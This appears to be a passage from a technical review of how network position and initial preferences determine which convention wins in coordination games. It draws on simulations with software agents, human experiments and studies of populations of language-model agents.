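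Position can also matter more for a fixed agent than for a learner. On a nine-leaf star of belief-based learners, the centre's starting lean has a quarter of the total influence. But if the centre always plays D, all the leaves end up favouring D whatever their starting leans, because the centre is their only neighbour.

If outcomes vary from run to run, the experimenter can raise each agent's starting lean by the same small amount, one agent at a time, and compare how often the winner changes. This can take many runs. Suppose 100 agents have equal weights and independent, normally distributed starting leans. Raising one agent's lean by one standard deviation changes the winner in about 4% of runs. Estimating that percentage with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 runs with the change and 5,000 without it. About 400 pairs of runs are enough if the two runs in each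 pair have the same starting leans apart from that change.

People remember earlier games, so they cannot repeat a run exactly. Researchers can recruit new groups, or relabel the actions so that experience from one game doesn't help players choose an action in the next. Researchers could create an initial preference through practice rounds against scripted partners, as long as the practice doesn't affect later payoffs.

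### Fixed agents in software populations

Most experiments with software agents fix the behaviour of some agents. Griffiths and Anand (2012), in *The Impact of Social Placement of Non-Learning Agents on Convention Emergence*, simulated 500 agents on random, scale-free and small-world networks with about 1,500 links each. A scale-free network has a few agents with very many links, and a small-world network combines local links with some long-distance ones. The agents chose between two actions and saw only their own rewards. Griffiths and Anand added up to 50 agents, all fixed on the same action, and measured how long it took 90% of the learners to agree.

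On the scale-free network, agents agreed faster when the fixed agents were placed by degree or betweenness than when they were placed at random, but only when there were more than five or six fixed agents. Degree and betweenness worked equally well on this network because they mostly selected the same agents. Speed is an indirect measure of influence, since a position that helps a group agree quickly may not determine what the group agrees on.

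To find out who decides, Franks, Griffiths and Anand (2013), in *Learning agent influence in MAS with complex social networks*, placed a single fixed agent among 1,000 and recorded how often its choice became the most common one. They took 45 networks from three real ones: emails at the company Enron, co-authorship among physicists, and connections between computers on the file-sharing service Gnutella. They used two games:

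- **A language game.** Each agent matches ten words to ten concepts and sometimes copies matches from neighbours who communicate successfully. There are ten billion possible conventions. The fixed agent wins if the most common vocabulary differs from its own in at most two matches.
- **A coordination game.** Agents choose among ten actions, earning 4 if they match a neighbour and losing 1 if they do not. They use a mixture of learning methods and choose at random 10% of the time. The fixed agent wins if its action is the most common.

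Of the 14 measures of position they tried, four correlated with influence in over 90% of the networks: degree, eigenvector centrality, the largest number of neighbours an agent shares with any one neighbour, and HITS, a method for ranking web pages. The table averages their results for a fixed agent in the position that scores highest on each measure.

| Placement | Language game, email and co-author networks | Language game, Gnutella | Coordination game, email and co-author networks | Coordination game, Gnutella |
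|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Degree | 48% | 19% | 42% | 19% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 47% | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| Shared neighbours | 46% | 10% | 38% | 19% |
| HITS | 46% | 27% | 40% | 24% |

With ten actions, an agent with no influence would win about 10% of the time. In the coordination game, a fixed agent in a random position won about that often, so it had no noticeable effect. A fixed agent in the best-connected position won about four times as often on the email and co-author networks.

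The rows for eigenvector centrality and HITS should be almost identical. HITS gives a high score to a page that receives links from pages that link to many high-scoring pages. When links run both ways, these scores are the leading eigenvector of G², which is normally also that of G. The difference may come from how the study calculated eigenvector centrality. *Learning Influence in Complex Social Networks*, the conference version by Franks, Griffiths and Anand, describes it as the time a random walk spends at each agent, which is proportional to degree on an undirected network. The journal version gives the usual formula, but also reports that the scores rose almost linearly with degree.

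If the software used the random walk, HITS is the better test of eigenvector centrality. HITS did about as well as degree on the email and co-author networks, and somewhat better on Gnutella. But the same agents often ranked highest on different measures. The top-five lists for the four measures contained only about eight different agents on average, out of a possible 20, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether influence follows degree or eigenvector centrality.

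It is better evidence that position matters even when agents learn in different ways. It does not test how much an initial preference matters, or the effects of accuracy and memory, because a fixed agent has none of these. The groups also did not fully agree. In the coordination game, three or four actions usually survived with similar numbers of supporters.

### Predicting influence by regression

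Franks and colleagues also tried to predict influence from several measures at once. This could help when nobody knows which measure suits the agents' learning rule.

1. Choose 50 positions in the network.
2. Place a fixed agent in each position in turn, run the simulation 20 times and record its average influence.
3. Calculate the measures of position for every agent.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded influence from these measures.
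5. Use the regression to predict the influence of every other position, then test the highest-ranked one with new runs.

The correlation between predicted and measured influence depended heavily on how Franks and colleagues chose the 50 positions. In an example network, fewer than 10% of positions accounted for almost all the predicted influence, so a random sample would contain few of them. With random samples from the email and co-author networks, the correlation in the language game was never above 0.34. When they took equal numbers of positions from each range of degrees, a regression on all 14 measures gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.93.

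A high correlation did not guarantee a good choice of position. On the same networks, the position that the 14-measure regression ranked first won only 20% of the time on average. The top choice of a regression on the four best measures won 52% of the time, slightly more than the top choice of any single measure. With 14 measures and only 50 positions, the larger regression may have fitted the general trend well but ranked the top positions poorly.

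In the coordination game, a fixed agent placed using the four-measure regression won only 24% of the time, compared with 42% for one placed by degree alone. Each position's score was the share of 20 runs that the agent won, which has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points for an agent that wins 10% of the time. In the language game, Franks and colleagues instead measured how similar the final vocabulary was to the fixed agent's, which gives more information per run. When they trained the regression on the language game and used it to choose positions in the coordination game, the fixed agent won 43% of the time. Experimenters should therefore record how far a group moved towards an agent's choice as well as which choice won.

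### A well-connected minority of people

The biased-voting experiments of Kearns and colleagues tested the effect of network position with human players. In the 27 of 81 games described earlier, the well-connected minority won whenever the group agreed. In an example of the payments from the lecture slides *Networked Games*, one type of player earns $1.50 if everyone chooses red and $0.50 if everyone chooses blue, and the other type earns the reverse.

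This payment difference is a permanent bias, so the theory predicts that the side with the larger weighted sum of biases will win. If all biases are equally strong, the minority needs more than half of the total influence to win. The advantage it needs depends on the size of the minority.

| Minority, out of 36 players | Average weight needed, relative to a majority member |
|---|---|
| 6 | More than 5 times |
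| 9 | More than 3 times |
| 14 | More than 1.6 times |

Comparing these ratios with the eigenvector weights of the actual networks would be a much stricter test than the minority's win. The minority held the positions with the most neighbours, so its win alone is consistent with both degree-based and eigenvector-based weights.

Another difference is that Guo's agents learn from payoffs as they play, whereas players in the voting game received none until it ended. They could only watch their neighbours' colours and judge whether to give way. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that well-connected people's biases count for more, but not the particular learning rule behind the weights.

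### Person and position

Under the eigenvector measure, two people in the same position can have different influence if they learn differently. Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (2010), studied this by moving the same 36 students between positions at random. In 18 consensus games, each student earned $2 if everyone chose the same colour, out of nine, within three minutes. In another 18 games on the same networks, each earned $2 if no two neighbours had the same colour. Judd and colleagues scrambled the colours separately for each player before every game, so one player's red could be another's blue and no habit could carry over between games.

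The networks started as six groups of six. Everyone within a group was linked, and single links joined the groups in a chain. Judd and colleagues then redirected a share of the links at random, ranging from none to all. The students solved 17 of the 18 consensus games, but took longer when the groups remained tightly knit. Most groups settled on a colour quickly, and the rest of the game was a contest between two or three colours. This fits the earlier analysis of communities, in which a split can grow almost as fast as agreement.

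Judd and colleagues measured influence in two ways:

- **Neighbourhood influence** gives a player credit when a neighbour switches to the player's current colour. The credit is one divided by the number of seconds since the player chose that colour, so it is 1/2 after two seconds and 1/5 after five. They divided the total by the player's number of neighbours and number of colour changes.
- **Outcome influence** is the time between a player's last colour change and the end of the game.

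Outcome influence differed significantly between people in both kinds of game, but neighbourhood influence did so only in the games where neighbours had to differ. Both measures were only weakly related to degree and centrality, so Judd and colleagues emphasised the individual more than their position in the network.

That conclusion is only weak evidence against the eigenvector measure. Dividing by the number of neighbours removes one of the main reasons a central player has more influence. The scores are also based on the timing of changes rather than on interventions, so if two players copy a third, the faster one can get credit for the slower one's change. A player who settles early on the winning colour gets a high outcome score even if no other player was watching.

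The results on individual behaviour are harder to interpret. Players who changed colour less often had more influence on both measures, with correlations between rate of change and influence of −0.40 to −0.51. We would expect this if steady players have long memories or act sharply on their preferences. But in the consensus games, players who spent more time on a colour that was less popular among their neighbours had less influence, whereas Guo's theory suggests that holding out should help. Part of this negative correlation may come from the outcome measure, because someone who holds out and then gives in must change colour late. In the biased-voting games, though, the stubborn players tended to earn the most.

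Neither set of games gave players a temporary starting preference and then let it fade, so the weight of an initial preference remains untested. The networks in both sets also stayed fixed during play. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, some players in a colour game could choose whom they observed or who observed them, and each earned an extra $0.50 if the group settled on their preferred colour. They avoided linking to people who already agreed with them. Such choices change G during the game, so weights calculated from the opening network would soon be out of date.

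### Whether people respond to the whole network

An agent's entry in an eigenvector depends on links far beyond its own neighbours. *Behavioral Attenuation in Networks* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's behaviour also depends on these distant links, and found that their choices rose with centrality but less than theory predicts. An earlier paper from the same team, *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), describes the design in detail.

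Groups of 25 people each chose an effort between 0 and 40 in each of 40 rounds. In the version where one player's effort makes a neighbour's more worthwhile, a player who chose effort s earned

s × (10 + 0.1 × total effort of neighbours) − s²/2

The best choice of s equals the term in brackets. In one network, each of five core players was linked to the other four and to four peripheral players. Each of the 20 peripheral players was linked to one core player. If everyone chooses the best effort, core effort is 10 + 0.4 × core effort + 0.4 × peripheral effort, and peripheral effort is 10 + 0.1 × core effort. Each core player's effort is then 25 and each peripheral player's is 12.5, which is ten times the player's Katz–Bonacich centrality.

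In the last ten rounds, core players chose effort levels of about 21.3 on average and peripheral players about 12.9. This difference was two-thirds of the predicted difference. On a random network, the slope of effort on predicted effort was similar, at 0.65. When a neighbour's effort made a player's own effort less worthwhile, the slopes were 0.88 on the core–periphery network and 0.68 on the random one.

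Players had little reason to correct the error. Given what the others chose, a core player would have earned the most with an effort of about 23.7. Choosing 21.3 instead reduced earnings by only about 1%, because earnings change very little near the best choice.

Researchers disagree about whether people look beyond their immediate neighbours. In another experiment on effort in networks, Gallo and Yan found that people based their decisions on their number of neighbours rather than the overall network. Choi and colleagues therefore ran another test in which players with higher centrality did not always have more neighbours. Effort still rose with centrality but did not rise steadily with the number of neighbours. People can behave this way without understanding the network, because they only need to respond to neighbours who respond to their own neighbours.

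The explanation changed between the two papers. Choi and colleagues proposed that people imitate players who earn a lot and hold similar positions. In the core–periphery game described above, this rule predicted individual choices well, and adding the best reply to the previous round barely improved the predictions. Guo and colleagues instead describe the behaviour as attenuation, in which people adjust incompletely to differences between positions and are drawn towards choices that generally pay well.

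Everyone in the main experiment saw the choices and earnings of all 25 players, so people could copy players who were not their neighbours. Such imitation would be a problem for the influence weights, because the Jacobian would then need entries for unlinked pairs. But the slopes stayed below 1 when players could not see one another's earnings, so copying the best-paid players cannot fully explain the low slopes.

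The effort game measures how position affects a player's own behaviour, which is closer to the response vector than to the influence vector. It has only one equilibrium, so it does not test whose starting lean decides between two outcomes. Attenuation can change the response and influence vectors in opposite directions. Suppose the centre of a nine-leaf star of otherwise identical belief-based learners responds to its neighbours only two-thirds as strongly as it should. Its entry in the response vector falls from 3 to 2.45 times a leaf's, but its influence rises from 3 to 3.67 times a leaf's, because the leaves sway it less. If central people under-respond in coordination games too, their starting leans may matter more than the network alone implies.

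## Influence in populations of language-model agents

Language models can play coordination games in groups of thousands, and an experimenter can set what each agent remembers before play begins. This makes them well suited to testing whose initial preferences decide the convention. But most studies so far have examined which convention a population adopts or how many committed agents can overturn it.

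### The naming game

In the naming game, two agents meet, each proposes a name for something, and both are rewarded if the names match. A single name can spread through the whole population even though agents are rewarded only for matching their current partner.

Passaro and colleagues used a version with two words, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". Each agent remembered its own word and its partner's from its last five meetings. Querying a language model at every meeting would have been too expensive, so they reused tables of behaviour from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). Flint's team had described every possible memory to a model and recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. There are 1,365 possible memories, so a table of that size can replace the model in populations of up to 100,000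 agents.

The tables came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which were released between May 2024 and March 2025. The study appeared in October 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

Passaro and colleagues compared four kinds of network. In one, any agent could meet any other. In another, each agent had four randomly chosen neighbours. In the other two, the number of neighbours varied between agents, only mildly in one but enough to create large hubs in the other.

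### Preferences that all agents share

In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network and at every population size, so a preference built into the model usually mattered more than the network.

All agents in a run used the same table and started with an empty memory, so they had the same initial preference. A weighted average of identical numbers is the same whatever the weights, so this result does not show that all positions have equal influence. To test that, an experimenter would have to give agents different initial preferences.

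Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. "She" won at least 95% of runs when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. "Tall" similarly lost to "short". Unequal influence cannot explain these reversals, because all agents in the four-neighbour network have the same centrality. Chance cannot explain them either, because the reversals became more consistent in larger populations.

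A more likely cause is that agents who keep meeting the same neighbours develop similar memories. Llama's results for "young" and "old" show that repeated contact can matter. Populations of 1,000 or more never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, they again found that the populations never agreed.

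A model's preference in isolation may not predict the group's choice. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can strengthen a model's preference, override it or create a new one, depending on the size of the group.

### When the starting majority matters

A shared preference does not always decide the outcome. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In their main simulations, one agent at a time saw the current opinions of the 49 others and chose its own. For almost all models and opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

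P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The parameter β measures how closely agents follow the majority, and h is their shared preference for the first opinion. The curve is the logit rule with 2β(m + h) in place of λq, so h acts as a permanent bias.

If β is below 1, the group always ends up on the side of its shared preference. If β is above 1, the starting majority can also matter, provided h is below a limit of about 0.14 when β is 1.5 and 0.27 when β is 2. For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the less favoured opinion can win if more than about 60% of agents hold it at the start.

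These conditions held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% with GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues also report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, so initial opinions may matter more in populations of newer models. Since every agent saw all the others, the experiment cannot show whether an agent's position in the network matters.

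An agent's own previous answer can also affect its next one. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model how it had previously answered a yes-or-no question and what share of its ten peers disagreed. The probability of switching rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched when about 70% or more of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched at 40% to 50%.

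The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On questions about attitudes, Gemini switched from yes to no at 63% disagreement but from no to yes only at 93%. On questions about values, it switched from yes to no at 85% and from no to yes at 63%.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 agents on each of ten networks and asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When 20% started with "yes", every run ended in agreement on "no". When 20% started with "no", the result depended on the network. Every run on a lattice, where agents were linked only to those nearby, reached agreement, but no run did when all agents were linked to each other.

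The thresholds for this question help explain the difference. An agent needed about 95% of the agents it saw to disagree with it before it switched from no to yes. When every agent sees all the others, an agent that says no sees only about 80% disagreement, so it rarely switches. On a lattice, some agents that say no have almost no neighbours who agree with them. They switch first, which leaves the remaining agents that say no more isolated.

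### Overturning a settled convention

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. They filled the other agents' memories with successful uses of one word, then had the committed agents always use the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. They tested populations of 10,000 and placed the committed agents at hubs, at random positions or at the positions with the fewest links.

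The table shows the median critical shares for the two networks in which agents have unequal numbers of neighbours. It also gives the share of all link ends held by the agents in each critical share, estimated from the networks' degrees. Each link has two ends, so an agent with ten neighbours holds ten link ends.

| Placement | Network with large hubs: agents needed | Link ends held | More even network: agents needed | Link ends held |
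|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Random | 16% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 35% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies widely, but their share of link ends is nearly constant within each network. This suggests that a committed agent's influence is roughly proportional to its degree. The share of link ends is also the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour is committed, so it measures how often ordinary agents encounter the new word.

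The medians combine results that differ widely between words and models. When committed agents were placed at random in a population where any two agents could meet, the median share needed to overturn Llama's preferred words was 24%, compared with 0.2% for its less preferred words. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 44% and 23%.

These shares do not show whose initial preferences decide the first convention, because a committed agent's preference never fades. In the naming game, agents remember only a fixed number of meetings. Hubs have more meetings, so their initial preferences fade faster than other agents' do, unlike in Guo's model.

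In a simplified version of the naming game, each meeting takes place on a randomly chosen link, and both agents then shift their beliefs slightly towards what their partner did. Let g be the change in an agent's average choice per unit of change in its belief when the agent is nearly indifferent. Small preferences grow if g is above 1.

On a star with nine leaves, the centre's influence relative to a leaf is then (√(16 + 9g²) − 4)/g. This is close to 1 when g is just above 1, about 1.6 when g is 2, and never more than 3. In Guo's model with summed payoffs and belief-based learning, it is always 3. A committed agent can therefore be very effective at a hub even if the hub's initial preference has little more influence than any other agent's.

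In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, hubs learned to coordinate slightly earlier than the least connected agents, reaching a given success rate first in 109 of 115 comparisons. But by then they had typically taken part in about eight times as many meetings, so they were learning less from each one.

### Memory, clusters and bridging agents

Longer memories can help one network settle and slow down another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied this in 432 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they also used to compare fictitious play with reinforcement learning. In 2,000 prompts without memory, the model chose almost uniformly among the ten letters, so it had no strong preference for any of them.

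The experiment used eight networks of 16 agents. Four, labelled decentralised, had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, labelled centralised, had longer paths and more clustering, with some agents bridging groups. Each round was a single meeting. The table shows how long the runs took to settle and how often partners matched at the end.

| Meetings remembered | Decentralised: rounds to settle | Final matches | Centralised: rounds to settle | Final matches |
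|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 99.6% | 926 | 94.2% |
| 10 | 615 | 85.2% | 190 | 89.1% |

A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing, even if several remained. When agents had long memories, the centralised networks settled quickly because each cluster agreed on its own letter and kept it. At every memory length, the centralised networks ended with more letters than the decentralised ones. As in the theory of cohesive groups, neighbours can match often without the whole network agreeing.

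Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that bridging agents, identified by their betweenness, matched their partners less often. Within a network, success was about 5 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in betweenness among agents that remembered two meetings, and 7 points lower among those that remembered five or ten. The relationship was negative in all eight networks. The likely reason is that bridging agents hear different letters from different groups, and a longer memory retains more of the conflicting letters.

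This penalty affects a bridging agent's own success and does not show how much the agent influences others. Every agent had three neighbours and learned in the same way, so all had equal eigenvector centrality, and the influence measure gives bridging agents the same weight as any other agent. A change in a bridging agent's behaviour might still decide whether two clusters agree.

### When contact does not lead to influence

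A link between two agents matters only if they use it and at least one responds to the other. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested both conditions. They ran groups of ten agents that chose among ten meaningless labels for 200 rounds, and changed who met whom during play. The models had 1.1 to 32 billion parameters and public weights, so Saab and Abdallah could read the probability each agent gave to every label as well as its choice.

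One rule let agents meet only if their preferences were similar. The table compares this rule with others in groups of four different models, counting only runs in which agents remembered past meetings.

| Who met whom | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Only agents with similar preferences | 21 of 126 |
| The same participants, paired at random | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, with participants also random | 78 of 126 |
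| Everyone, with the most similar agents paired | 0 of 18 |
| Agents from different groups first | 14 of 18 |

The similarity rule prevented agreement by keeping different groups apart and leaving some agents without partners for long periods. Influence weights calculated from the initial network would soon be out of date, as they would be when people choose their own links.

The agents needed memory to agree. In groups of randomly paired copies of a single model, none of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement.

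Even frequent contact sometimes produced little influence. In one mixed group, agents based on Yi-1.5-6B met other models about a thousand times under each of several pairing rules. When the Yi agents saw a different label, they adopted it only 1.5% to 3.0% of the time, and the other models adopted Yi's label 0.4% to 5.7% of the time. Yet groups of only Yi agents almost always reached agreement. In such a mixed group, the Jacobian entries between Yi and the other models would be close to zero, even though the agents were linked.

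Models also differ in how much weight they give to recent meetings. Saab and Abdallah showed two models a history in which one label appeared twice and another appeared once, at the end. Qwen2.5-14B favoured the most recent label in 91.6% of tests, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B did so in 25.0%. The smaller model behaves as if it has a higher forgetting rate, which in Guo's theory would reduce the influence of its initial preference.

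### Computing an influence vector for language models

To calculate influence weights for a population of language models, a researcher has to measure how each model responds to its neighbours near indifference. The following steps apply to agents without memory that reconsider their choices at a steady rate.

1. Choose two actions that the models like equally. If the models share a preference, find the unstable point between the two outcomes and measure responses there instead.
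2. For each model and each number of neighbours, measure how often it plays D when slightly more or slightly fewer than half of its neighbours do. The slope β is the change in its frequency of D divided by the change in the share of neighbours playing D.
3. Fill in the Jacobian. The effect of neighbour j on agent i is β_i divided by i's number of neighbours, and every diagonal entry is −1.
4. Calculate the leading left eigenvector. Its entries are the weights on the agents' initial frequencies of playing D.
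5. Run the real agents from several different starting points and compare the outcomes with the prediction.

If every agent has the same slope β, the growth rate is β − 1 and influence is proportional to degree, as it is when agents average their payoffs. Differences in slope change how influence is distributed. On a star with nine leaves, the centre has nine times the influence of a leaf if all slopes are equal. If the centre's slope is half that of a leaf, this ratio rises to about 12.7, and the centre's share of total influence rises from 50% to 59%.

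The slope may well vary with the number of neighbours. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, cite experiments in which language models followed a majority less strongly in larger groups. They also measured how likely Mistral 7B was to share a social media post after some of its contacts had shared it. The model shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had, and between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the content, when 20 of 100 had.

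Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict how far posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched simulations that queried the model at every step. When they ignored the number of contacts and used an average response, the predictions were often wrong, especially on networks with large hubs. Their experiment is not a coordination game, because sharing a post is irreversible, but the results show that one fitted slope may not be enough for a whole network.

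Measuring the full response took about two million queries per post. Calculating influence weights requires only the slope near indifference, but estimating that slope still takes many queries. Suppose we ask an agent with 20 neighbours what it would do if 9 of them played D, and what it would do if 11 did. With 200 queries for each case, the slope has a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to be useful when β is between 1 and 2. With 5,000 queries for each, the standard error falls to 0.1. Reading probabilities directly from an open-weight model avoids this sampling error.

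Memory makes the calculation larger. Passaro and colleagues give equations for the probability that each agent has each of the 1,365 possible memories, and linearising them would give a separate weight for every combination of agent and memory. But the equations treat neighbours' memories as independent, so they would leave out the effects of repeated contact described above.

No published study appears to have calculated an influence vector in this way for language models playing a coordination game, but several have done parts of the calculation. *ValueFlow* (2026) fits a straight line to how an agent's expressed values change with the average of its peers' values. *Contagion Networks* (2026) linearises the dynamics of agents that evaluate one another and uses the leading eigenvalue to determine whether small differences grow. De Marzo and colleagues' curve gives the slope β for a group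 in which every agent sees all the others.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, come closest to showing whose initial preferences decide the outcome, because they calculate how much each agent's initial belief contributes to the group's final estimate. In their model, agents average what they hear but may concentrate on a few prominent sources. If they pay equal attention to all their neighbours, the long-run weights match those of the DeGroot model, and the group's estimate on a nine-leaf star is only as accurate as the average of 3.6 independent opinions. If attention is narrow enough and almost everyone focuses on the same agent, the estimate is no more accurate than the average of eight independent opinions, however large the group.

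Liu and colleagues derive the weights from an assumed rule for how agents divide their attention, rather than by measuring how agents respond when they are nearly indifferent. Their agents also estimate a quantity instead of choosing between two conventions, so the study does not test whether a weighted sum of initial preferences predicts which convention wins.
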